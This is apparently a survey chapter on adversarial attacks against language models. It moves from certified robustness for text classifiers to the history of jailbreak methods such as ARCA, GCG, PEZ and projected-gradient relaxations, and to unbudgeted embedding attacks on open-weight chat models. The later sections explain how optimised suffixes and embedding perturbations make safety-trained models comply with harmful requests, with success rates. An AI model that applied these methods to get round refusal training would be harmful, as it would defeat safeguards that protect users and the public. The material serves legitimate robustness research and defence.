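A certificate of robustness doesn't depend on how good the attack is. Huang and colleagues obtained one with interval bound propagation, a method from image research, as did Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The method replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it.

For a word with allowed substitutes $S$, the range of coordinate $j$ of the embedding runs from the lowest to the highest value among the substitutes:

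$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in S} e_{w,j}, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} e_{w,j}.$$

Together these ranges form a box around the allowed words. Each layer then turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs. For a weighted sum $\sum_j a_j z_j$, the lowest possible value is

$$\sum_{a_j > 0} a_j \ell_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j ,$$

and swapping $\ell$ and $u$ gives the highest. For an increasing function, it is enough to apply the function to both ends. If the correct class's lowest possible score at the output is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no combination of allowed swaps can change the prediction.

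In the four-word classifier, suppose an attacker may replace *good* with *decent*. The box runs from 0.8 to 1 in $x$ and from 0.5 to 0.9 in $y$. Then $2x$ lies between 1.6 and 2, and $4y^2$ between 1 and 3.24, so the score $2x - 4y^2$ lies between $1.6 - 3.24 = -1.64$ and $2 - 1 = 1$. The range includes negative scores, so there is no certificate, which is correct because *decent* does change the prediction.

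Now suppose training moves *decent* and leaves everything else alone. The table shows two possible new positions.

| Embedding of *decent* | Its score | Range from the box | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.9), the original | −1.64 | −1.64 to 1.00 | No |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | −0.20 to 1.84 | No |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.84 | 0.20 to 1.64 | Yes |

In the second row, both words are favourable but the proof fails. The low end of the range comes from the corner (0.4, 0.5), which combines the $x$ of *decent* with the $y$ of *good* and matches neither word. The convex hull of the two words is the line between them, and along it the score never falls below 0.64. The hull therefore describes the allowed swaps better than a box does, but it is much harder to pass through a network.

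The ranges get looser at every layer, since each calculation ignores how its inputs vary together. For an ordinarily trained network they are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep them narrow, by adding the highest possible loss to the ordinary one:

$$\min_\theta \sum \Big[(1 - \kappa)\, L + \kappa\, L_{\text{upper}}\Big].$$

They also passed each word's embedding through an extra trainable layer before calculating the box, so that training could rearrange the synonyms to fit a box more tightly. Without this layer, certified accuracy on held-out training reviews was at most 52.2%.

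### Certified accuracy on movie reviews

Jia and colleagues took each word's substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings. The median IMDB review had about $10^{31}$ possible variants. The table gives results for a convolutional network on 1,000 reviews.

| Training | Under genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random synonym swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
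| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true figure lies between 74.2% and 75.0% for the last model, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the model trained on random swaps. Computing certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The certified model did not fit even its training data well, reaching 86% accuracy there, and making it larger didn't help.

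A simpler way to get a guarantee is to give all synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping them doesn't change the model's output. But synonyms have synonyms of their own, and Jia and colleagues found that linking them all would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that included *good*, *bad*, *excellent* and *terrible*. Dong and colleagues tried this kind of grouping on IMDB and got 71.3% accuracy, with or without an attack.

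Both 2019 studies used shallow networks, and interval bounds have not transferred well to deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no result for them on BERT because they became too loose to use. A different method in the same paper certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to one model, one text and one set of allowed changes. Jia and colleagues allowed only some of the swaps on their synonym list, using a language model to rule out those that made the text much less probable. When Zhou and colleagues removed this filter from the genetic attack, an interval-trained convolutional network's accuracy under attack fell from 75.0% to 70.9%. This is below the certified 74.2% but consistent with the certificate, which didn't cover the swaps that the filter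 had excluded.

The number of changes can also be part of the set. Jia and colleagues allowed every word to change at once, while Huang and colleagues allowed at most $\delta$ changes, which permits a tighter region. If $x_0$ is the vector for the whole text and $p_m$ is the vector after the single swap $m$, their region is the convex hull of $x_0$ and the points

$$x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0).$$

Stretching each single swap by a factor of $\delta$ is enough to include all texts with up to $\delta$ swaps at different positions. For example, two swaps that add $d_1$ and $d_2$ give $x_0 + d_1 + d_2$, which is halfway between $x_0 + 2d_1$ and $x_0 + 2d_2$. A certificate for three swaps does not cover texts with four.

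The largest gap is that neither method covers changes outside the list, including missing substitutes, paraphrases, and inserted or deleted words. An attacker could put a trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a certified review, and the certificate would not cover the change. Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work and point out that typos would allow many more variants of each word than synonyms do.

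A substitution list can also be too broad. If it pairs *cheap* with *pricey*, as GloVe neighbours can, the defender trains the model to ignore a difference that matters, and a robustness certificate is then evidence that the model has this flaw.

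## Why embedding perturbations were thought unrealistic for text

Training on perturbed embeddings can make a classifier harder to attack, but the researchers who introduced it did not expect anyone to attack a deployed model by perturbing its embeddings. The case against such an attack has four premises:

1. An attacker supplies text and can't reach the embedding layer.
2. A perturbed embedding matches no word, so no text produces it.
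3. Two vectors can be close together and still differ in meaning.
4. Every model has its own embeddings, so a perturbation computed on one model doesn't carry over to another.

If all four premises hold, embedding perturbations may be useful in training but are not a security threat. The premises come from different papers written between 2016 and 2023, and some depend on who the attacker is.

### An attacker who can only type

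Miyato and colleagues wrote that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that the adversary "presumably does not have access to the word embedding layer". They therefore dropped the claim, made earlier for images, that adversarial training was a defence, and offered their method "exclusively" as a regulariser.

The two reasons rule out the attack only in combination. Someone who could write directly to the embedding layer could use a vector that matches no word, and someone limited to text could still use any perturbation that landed on a word. With a vocabulary $V$, a text of $n$ tokens can produce at most $|V|^n$ different inputs, and a gradient step almost never ends exactly on one of them.

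La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, stated the difference formally. For a text of $l$ words with embeddings $x$, they compared two sets:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}, \qquad D_\epsilon(x) = B_\epsilon(x) \cap E(V)^l .$$

The ball $B_\epsilon$ contains all vectors within the budget, and $D_\epsilon$ contains only those that consist of real word embeddings. A model is robust in the continuous sense if its prediction is the same throughout $B_\epsilon$, and in the discrete sense if it is the same throughout $D_\epsilon$. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness with the same $\epsilon$, because $D_\epsilon$ lies inside $B_\epsilon$, but the converse is generally false.

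La Malfa and Kwiatkowska consider the continuous test a poor one for language. A model might handle every real substitute correctly and still fail because of a small patch of vectors that match no word. Passing also shows little if the ball contains hardly any text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied this second problem in classifiers that represent a whole sentence by one vector. They used software that proves a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a region, and noted that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to valid sentences. Smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences. Regions built around a sentence and its rewordings were easier to verify and contained more new sentences, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

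### Close vectors with different meanings

Adversarial training also needs the correct answer to stay the same after the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues kept the perturbation's norm small "to preserve the semantics" and assumed that the prediction should not change. They worked with embeddings because a word's meaning depends on its context, so without human checks it is hard to replace words and keep the correct answer the same.

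Readers cannot check this assumption while the perturbed vector lies between words. In the four-word classifier, nobody can say whether the point (0.91, 0.68) is favourable. Readers can judge a perturbation only once it reaches another word, and by then the meaning may have changed. For example, in Miyato and colleagues' baseline, *bad* was the third-nearest neighbour of *good*.

Adjusting the embeddings helps less than one might hope. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that an attack had replaced in AG News stories and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each in counter-fitted embeddings, which had been the usual remedy for antonyms.

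| Type of neighbour | Average number among 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the story | 0.22 |
| Synonym in some other sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Anything else | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting had removed the antonyms from the neighbourhood but had not filled it with synonyms. Chiang and Lee used a strict test, counting a word as a synonym only if WordNet, a database of word senses, lists it as one. Some of the 27 will therefore still be usable substitutes.

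Synonym lists can also supply words that don't fit the sentence. PWWS, one of the attacks in the previous section, takes its replacements from WordNet. Of the 26,600 words it swapped, only 20% were replaced with synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were replaced with synonyms in a different sense. *Urge* is a synonym of *recommend* when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not in the review "I highly recommend it".

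### Measuring meaning on both sides of a translation

Michel and colleagues required an adversarial example to preserve meaning in the source sentence and destroy it in the output. Otherwise, an attack could succeed just by changing the meaning of its input. Turning "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", for example, would count as a successful attack on a translation model, even though the translation should change.

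Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let $d_{\text{tgt}}$ be the relative fall in the translation's similarity to a reference translation, counted as zero if the translation gets no worse. The attack's success is

$$\mathcal{S} = s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} .$$

A value above 1 means that $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$, so the attack did more damage to the output than to the input.

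Human judgement was the standard for similarity. Annotators rated pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, with both sentences well formed). A rating of 4 allowed unnatural wording if the meaning was essentially equal. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. They rated 900 pairs of French source sentences, 300 for each of the three attacks described earlier (any word, ten nearest neighbours, swapped letters), and 1,200 pairs of English translations.

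Michel and colleagues chose chrF as their automatic score because it correlated best with these ratings. On the French pairs, its correlation was 0.586, compared with 0.440 for METEOR and 0.415 for BLEU. On the English pairs, chrF and METEOR were close, at 0.497 and 0.478, while BLEU was at 0.357.

They ran the three attacks on two kinds of translation model, with word and subword tokens, from French, German and Czech into English. The table adds up their average scores for each of the twelve combinations.

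| Allowed replacements | Lowest and highest success | Combinations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.93 to 1.01 | 1 of 12 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0 of 12 |
| Swapped letters | 1.03 to 1.10 | 12 of 12 |

The nearest-neighbour attack is the closest textual equivalent of a small embedding perturbation, and on average it never damaged the translation more than it damaged the original sentence. In ten of the twelve combinations, it had a lower success score than the attack that could use any word. The human ratings support this reading. Of the French pairs that annotators rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78, while the neighbour attack's averages on French were between 76.5 and 78.0.

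The good result for swapped letters is less reliable, because chrF penalises misspellings only lightly. The correlation between chrF and human ratings was 0.383 on the pairs with swapped letters, compared with 0.606 on the neighbour pairs. By METEOR, the neighbour attack preserved the source better for Czech and German.

Changes of meaning also matter for defence. Michel and colleagues trained French-to-English models entirely on altered sentences, paired with the original translations. With unrestricted swaps, chrF on clean text fell from 55.67 to 53.39, probably because many of the translations no longer matched the altered sentences. A letter-swapping attack then reduced the translation score by 25.7%, slightly more than the 23.6% for an ordinary model. A model trained on swapped letters still scored 55.60 on clean text, and the attack reduced its score by only 15.7%.

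### Real words did not solve the problem

A text attack at least produces inputs that someone could send. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked whether two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, also preserved meaning. Both replace words with nearby ones in counter-fitted embeddings, and both were presented as keeping the meaning and grammar intact without making readers suspicious.

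Earlier studies had often asked people how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues suspected that readers would call two texts similar just because few words differed, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. A grammar checker found that 38% of the alterations introduced errors. Judges who saw a mixture of real and TextFooler-altered film-review snippets correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

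TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in one positive snippet to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction switched to negative, which is arguably correct for the altered text.

Morris and colleagues then raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between sentence vectors and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the effect of these stricter rules on attacks against BERT. The researchers collected human ratings for three of the datasets.

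| Dataset | Meaning rating, original and strict rules | Attack success, original and strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| SNLI | | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| MNLI | | 95.1%, 14.8% |

Most of the original attacks' success therefore depended on changes that the stricter rules excluded. Some of those changes were probably harmless, since a strict filter also rejects good substitutes. A better search might find more successful attacks among the substitutions still allowed, but GeneticAttack's slower search raised the success rate on Rotten Tomatoes only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

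The limit on distance between words reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence rule raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. Distance in embedding space can be a useful filter when the threshold is strict and the embeddings separate opposites, though it doesn't guarantee that two words have the same meaning.

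These findings also affect the defence results in the previous section. Li and colleagues' benchmark allowed altered texts with a sentence similarity as low as 0.84, far below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues found necessary. If the two scores are comparable, some of the models' apparent errors under attack were reasonable responses to texts whose meaning had changed, and the models were more robust than their accuracy suggests. The objection about meaning therefore applies to word swaps as well as to embedding perturbations.

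### A perturbation fits one model's embeddings

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why researchers usually did not consider embedding perturbations. Different models have different embedding spaces, so the perturbations can't transfer directly from one model to another. Most studies also aimed at attacks on closed models behind an API, which usually accepts only text.

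An embedding perturbation that fools one classifier may not fool another with different embeddings. Suppose a second version of the four-word classifier stores each word's two coordinates in the opposite order, so that *good* is at (0.5, 1), and its score function is adjusted so that every word's score is unchanged. The perturbation (−0.09, 0.18) lowers the score of *good* from 1.00 to −0.02 in the first classifier but raises it to 1.68 in the second. Replacing *good* with *decent* fools both because they give each word the same score.

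Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved a general version of this for a simple model. Let one network compute $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two then give the same output for every input. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation, however, changes their outputs by different amounts:

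$$\Delta_{\text{first}} = w \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{second}} = w \cdot Q\delta .$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{H}$ in $H$ dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the second change is typically about 1.6% of the intended effect, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

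Gupta and colleagues also tested language models, because real models are not random rotations of each other. They optimised a sequence of 80 freely adjustable embeddings to make one model comply with harmful requests, then placed it before the same kind of request to other models with embeddings of the same length. It mostly failed to make those models' answers more harmful, except when their representations were closely aligned with the first model's. The premise about transfer is therefore a good general rule, but an attack may still transfer between two models that are similar enough.

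### Is an embedding adversary "strictly stronger"?

One reply to the charge that embedding perturbations are unrealistic is that a model that withstands every small change to its embeddings, including changes no text could produce, ought to withstand the changes that text can produce. Zhu and colleagues claimed that their embedding adversary was "strictly stronger" than an adversary limited to text, because it could change embeddings in ways that changing words cannot.

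For a fixed budget, the claim is correct. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of realisable inputs with the same number of tokens as $X$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon} L(X + \delta) \;\ge\; \max_{\substack{X' \in \mathcal{R} \\ \|X' - X\|_F \le \epsilon}} L(X') ,$$

since the left side searches everything the right side does and more. But a text attacker has no reason to respect $\epsilon$. Someone who types *decent* instead of *good* doesn't know or care how far apart the two embeddings are. The embedding adversary is only sure to be at least as strong if its budget reaches the substitutes that the attacker would use.

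This is easy to check with the four-word classifier. The table gives the lowest score each adversary can reach from *good* with each of three budgets.

| Budget | Words within the budget | Lowest score of any such word | Lowest score of any vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | good | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.45 | good, decent | −1.64 | −1.73 |
| 1.52 | good, decent, bad, table | −2.00 | −14.5 |

With a perturbation budget of 0.2, the ball around the original word's embedding contains no other word, so even perfect robustness inside it would not show that the model is robust to word swaps. A budget of 0.45 is large enough to include *decent*, so robustness inside that ball would cover the swap to *decent*. At this budget, an adversary that perturbs the embedding does slightly more damage than the swap.

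If the budget is instead as large as 1.52, the ball contains every word, including *bad*, which the classifier should not label as favourable. The worst vector in the ball scores −14.5, far below any word, so training against it would mostly prepare the classifier for inputs it will never receive.

Longer texts need larger budgets. If an attacker replaces $k$ words and each replacement is a distance $D$ from the original word, the whole perturbation has a norm of $\sqrt{k}\,D$. Nine swaps at a distance of 0.45 each would need a budget of about 1.35.

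FreeLB's perturbation budgets ranged from 0.15 to 0.6 for a whole text, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses them for its FreeLB baseline. Whether a perturbation of 0.6 can reach another token's embedding depends on the scale of the model's embeddings, which Zhu and colleagues did not normalise. FreeLB++, the version by Li and colleagues, removes the limit on perturbation size and takes more steps.

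*SemRoDe* (2024) describes how, after enough of those extra steps, a perturbed embedding moves so close to a neighbouring token that projection returns the neighbour instead of the original. The new token is not guaranteed to be a synonym, and training got worse when such substitutions became frequent. This fits the pattern in the table, where a budget has to be large enough to reach a real substitute but not so large that it also includes words that aren't substitutes.

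Even if $\delta$ could be arbitrarily large, adding it to $X$ couldn't imitate an attacker who inserts a trigger phrase or deletes a word, because it moves the existing embeddings without changing how many there are. A misspelling can also change that number by splitting one token into several. Finally, the inequality concerns the worst perturbation in the ball, but FreeLB searches for it with only two or three gradient steps.

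The evidence that embedding training protects against altered text therefore comes from attacks on the trained models, where even ordinary FreeLB helped considerably, and not from the "strictly stronger" claim. Miyato and colleagues conceded more than they had to, because a perturbation that is useless to an attacker can still be useful in a defence.

### When the attacker has the model

Miyato and colleagues wrote "presumably" about access because they had in mind one party running the classifier and another sending it text. With an open-weight model, the attacker can run the model themselves, skip the tokeniser and the embedding lookup, and pass any vectors they like to the next layer.

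Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that someone who wants a chat model to produce instructions for malicious software, misinformation or automated "troll" replies can download a model and attack their own copy, without breaking into anyone else's system. Schwinn and colleagues did this with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and got an open-weight chat model to start complying with every harmful request in their test.

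Open weights make the first premise false. The perturbed vectors still match no words, but the attacker never has to turn them into text. The vectors would also probably fail on a different model, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to attack the one on their own computer.

The premise about meaning depends on the attacker's purpose rather than on access. Morris and colleagues had already argued that different attacks need different constraints. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs grammatical text. People who download an illegally copied document may not mind that someone altered it to evade a filter, as long as they can read it. An attacker who disguises an insult to evade a toxicity filter still needs the reader to understand it.

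An attacker who writes the entire prompt for a chat model has no original text to preserve. Limiting the size of the perturbation, which was meant to keep the altered input close in meaning to the original, therefore no longer serves a purpose. Success depends on the model's output, and the prompt can be nonsense, as the trigger phrases for GPT-2 were in 2019.

### Models behind a text interface

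The first two premises still hold for a model that outsiders can reach only by sending text. Every input the model receives corresponds to real text. An attacker can perturb embeddings on another model to look for promising words, but must then submit text, and projecting a perturbed vector onto the nearest word usually gives back the original word.

This restricts the form of the attack but doesn't make the model safe. Text can transfer between models even when embeddings do not. Gupta and colleagues optimised nonsense text on pairs of open models that accept both images and text, then tried it on 14 others without showing them any images. Even for a single attack, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across those 14 models.

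The protection also applies only to text-only interfaces. Many models now accept images, which an image encoder turns into vectors that enter the language model alongside the word embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any token, so an attacker who uploads an image avoids some of the limits of a text interface. Two earlier studies found that images optimised to jailbreak one such model did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues later got such images to transfer, but only between models whose internal representations of images were closely aligned.

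## What jailbreak research kept and what it dropped

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who gets past that training obtains a whole harmful answer, rather than the wrong label produced by an attack on a classifier. Text attacks developed for classifiers mostly failed against chat models at first. In July 2023 a small extension of AutoPrompt succeeded, and within a year researchers had also revived relaxations, embedding perturbations and adversarial training on embeddings.

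### Older text attacks fail on chat models

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two attacks, GBDA and ARCA, on three open models. ARCA is a descendant of HotFlip that computes the gradient at several candidate tokens instead of only at the current one. They left out HotFlip and the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues because ARCA generalises and outperforms both.

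Each test used a harmless conversation. The attacker controlled up to 30 tokens of the user's message and had to make the model produce a chosen toxic text of one to three tokens. The table shows how often this worked when the attacker's tokens came before or after the user's question.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
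| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-2 had no chat or safety training. Carlini and colleagues describe the LLaMA model they tested as a chat model without safety training, and Vicuna as a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. Vicuna resisted both attacks almost completely, either because it was robust or because the attacks were weak.

To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases known to have a solution. They looked for phrases after which GPT-2 nearly always predicts the same next token, as it predicts *Obama* after *Barack*. They then put up to a million token sequences in front of each phrase and recorded what GPT-2 predicted. A few sequences changed the prediction. For example, with an opening bracket before *Barack*, GPT-2 may predict a closing bracket. The attack succeeded if it found any sequence that produced such a rare prediction.

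Brute force solved every case by construction. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%, rising to 30.6% and 9.5% with ten times as many tokens. Attacks that miss most of the solutions known to exist can't show that a model is safe, so Vicuna's good results were not evidence of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, using PGD on the pixels. The attack produced the chosen toxic text every time, on every model they tried. This shows that harmful inputs exist in the continuous space, where vectors don't have to match any token, but it doesn't prove that some text would have the same effect. They conjectured that a better text attack might make a safety-trained model produce harmful output.

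### What makes a chat model harder to attack

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes the right one. A chat model has to produce particular tokens in order, and the probability of a target text $y$ after the prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) .$$

If the model gives each of 16 target tokens a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of only 19%. But length can't explain the failures on Vicuna, where the targets had at most three tokens.

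The chat format was probably a larger obstacle. A chat program places fixed markers between the user's message and the model's answer, so the attacker never controls the tokens just before the output. ARCA's developers had assumed that the attacker did control them, and even then ARCA got toxic output from GPT-2 less than 40% of the time. Distance from the output also matters, since ARCA's success on LLaMA fell from 61% to 2% when the user's question stood between the attacker's tokens and the answer.

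Safety training also made attacks harder, since ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna with its tokens in the same place. GBDA was also limited because the words drawn from its mixtures have to work together. Against a classifier, it was usually enough to change a few words and redraw until one version succeeded.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) suggests that earlier researchers worked hard on constraints because they mostly attacked classifiers. Their main difficulty was keeping the altered text close enough to the original that the correct label stayed the same. Unreadable text that fools a sentiment classifier proves very little. On this account, searching for any text at all that would produce a given output became worthwhile only with capable chat models.

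### Greedy coordinate gradient considers every position

Zou and colleagues left the harmful request as it was and optimised a suffix $s$ after it. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a target response $y^*$:

$$L(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s) .$$

The target is only the opening of an answer, which agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to comply. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already used this trick, and Carlini and colleagues had also targeted only the start of the output.

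The search is called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, and Zou and colleagues trace it to HotFlip and AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt made and checked its gradient shortlist for only one position at a time, whereas GCG makes a shortlist for every position in the suffix. If $x_i^{(w)}$ is the entry for token $w$ in the one-hot vector at position $i$, the shortlist is

$$C_i = \operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{w \in V} \left[ -\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(w)}} \right] .$$

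The search then randomly samples swaps from the combined shortlists, runs the model on each, and makes the swap with the lowest true loss.

A step of GCG takes no more forward passes than a step of AutoPrompt, because GCG spreads the same number of trials over all the positions instead of testing them all at one. Suppose that only one position in ten currently has a swap that helps. A step of AutoPrompt achieves nothing unless it picks such a position, while GCG tests some swaps there in almost every step.

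### GCG against AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which is a more careful form of projection. It keeps a continuous vector for each position, runs the model on the nearest token's embedding, and applies the resulting gradient to the continuous vector, so small steps can add up.

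In the four-word classifier, a step of 0.2 from *good* leads to (0.91, 0.68), which projects back to *good*, so a one-step attack leaves the word unchanged. PEZ stores the unprojected point, computes the gradient at *good* again, and takes a second step from the stored point to (0.82, 0.86), where the nearest word is *decent*. Small steps can therefore add up even when projection would undo each one alone, but the nearest word can still be a poor choice.

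The comparison had three parts. In the first, the model had to reproduce a harmful text exactly. In the second, it had to make a reasonable attempt to fulfil a harmful request, with a separate suffix for each request. In the third, the attacker optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones.

| Model | Method | Exact text | Single request | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
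| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

The two methods that test real tokens worked at least some of the time, while the two that work through continuous vectors failed almost completely. GCG clearly beat AutoPrompt on exact texts. On single requests, its advantage was small for Vicuna, and its lead of 11 requests in 100 for Llama-2 could be chance. The gap on new requests is much larger, but each figure comes from a single optimised suffix, so part of the gap may be luck.

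AutoPrompt dates from 2020, yet it had a 95% success rate on Vicuna, compared with 8% for the strongest older attack that Carlini and colleagues tried. The two tests differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is the target. Carlini and colleagues wanted the model to produce a toxic phrase in the middle of an innocent conversation, whereas Zou and colleagues asked for something harmful and only needed the model to agree. Much of the breakthrough may have come from that choice of target, with the improved search helping on harder models and when the model had to output an exact text.

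GCG also took the idea of a universal phrase from Wallace and colleagues. Like the trigger search, it sums gradients over several requests, but it adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. The sum can also include several models if they share a tokeniser, because a one-hot gradient has one entry per token and those entries match across the models. Adding embedding gradients from different models would make no sense.

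Suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models also worked on commercial ones. When they tried several suffixes for each request, at least one worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. (The paper elsewhere gives 53.6% for GPT-4.) Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the suffixes transferred best to OpenAI's models. All of these models date from 2023. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working.

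A later test is a better guide to the method itself. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on defences, tested GCG on four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 that had no extra protection. GCG succeeded on between 47.5% and 85% of requests.

### Relaxed prompts return

Testing real tokens is slow because an attack like GCG typically runs the model more than 100,000 times. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) therefore returned to relaxation. Like GBDA, its method gives the model mixtures of token embeddings, but it takes gradient steps directly on the mixture weights, whereas GBDA takes them on scores that a softmax turns into weights.

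After such a step the weights may be negative or fail to add up to 1. The method then moves to the nearest valid set of weights, which is the "projection" in its name and has nothing to do with finding the nearest word. If $s_j$ is the weight of token $j$ after the step, the corrected weight is

$$p_j = \max(s_j - \psi,\, 0),$$

with $\psi$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

In the four-word classifier, suppose that *good* has all the weight and the attacker takes a gradient step of size 0.5 to raise the loss. The weights become 1.00 for *good*, 0.27 for *decent*, 0.40 for *bad* and −0.86 for *table*. Subtracting 0.22 from each and setting negative results to zero gives 0.78, 0.04, 0.18 and 0. A softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero, so with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many tiny weights can add up to a large share of the mixture. In one example from Geisler and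 colleagues, this correction reduced about 65,000 possible tokens per position to around ten.

A second correction limits how evenly the weights may be spread, which they measure with the Gini index,

$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2 .$$

It is zero when one token has all the weight and 0.36 for the mixture above. After every step, the method also picks the token with the most weight at each position, runs the model on that real text, and saves the best text so far. GBDA tried real tokens only at the end.

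With 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues' new method succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. The test used 100 prompts, so the difference between the first two could be chance. Their more important claim is that the new method reaches the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. That advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers ran 25 prompts at once and divided the time among them, and had tuned their settings on Vicuna with half of the test prompts.

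GBDA's 40% is also far above the 4% that Zou and colleagues measured on a Vicuna model. Geisler and colleagues tuned GBDA extensively and counted any answer without certain refusal phrases as a success, even if it was useless. Poor settings therefore probably exaggerated GBDA's earlier failure a little, though GBDA still did much worse than the other two.

In their abstract, Geisler and colleagues credit the improvement to careful control of the relaxation error, but their experiments only partly support this. The average loss was 0.092 without the Gini correction and another addition that lets the prompt change length, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors are 0.014 and 0.009, so the difference may be noise. Most of the gain over GBDA seems to come from working directly on the weights, as they themselves conclude.

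*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) adds regularisation to a relaxed attack. It names GCG's running time and memory use as weaknesses, and traces this family of attacks back to work by Wallace, Shin, Guo and their colleagues. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the method of Geisler and colleagues but replaces the fixed target response. At each step, the attack samples several answers to the current prompt from the model and computes the loss from those, so the attacker no longer has to guess how a successful answer would begin.

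### Embedding attacks without a budget

All of these methods end by producing text that someone could type. The 2023 attack by Schwinn and colleagues on open-weight models omitted that step. It took repeated steps based on the sign of the gradient, as in image research, but did not pull the perturbation back within a size limit.

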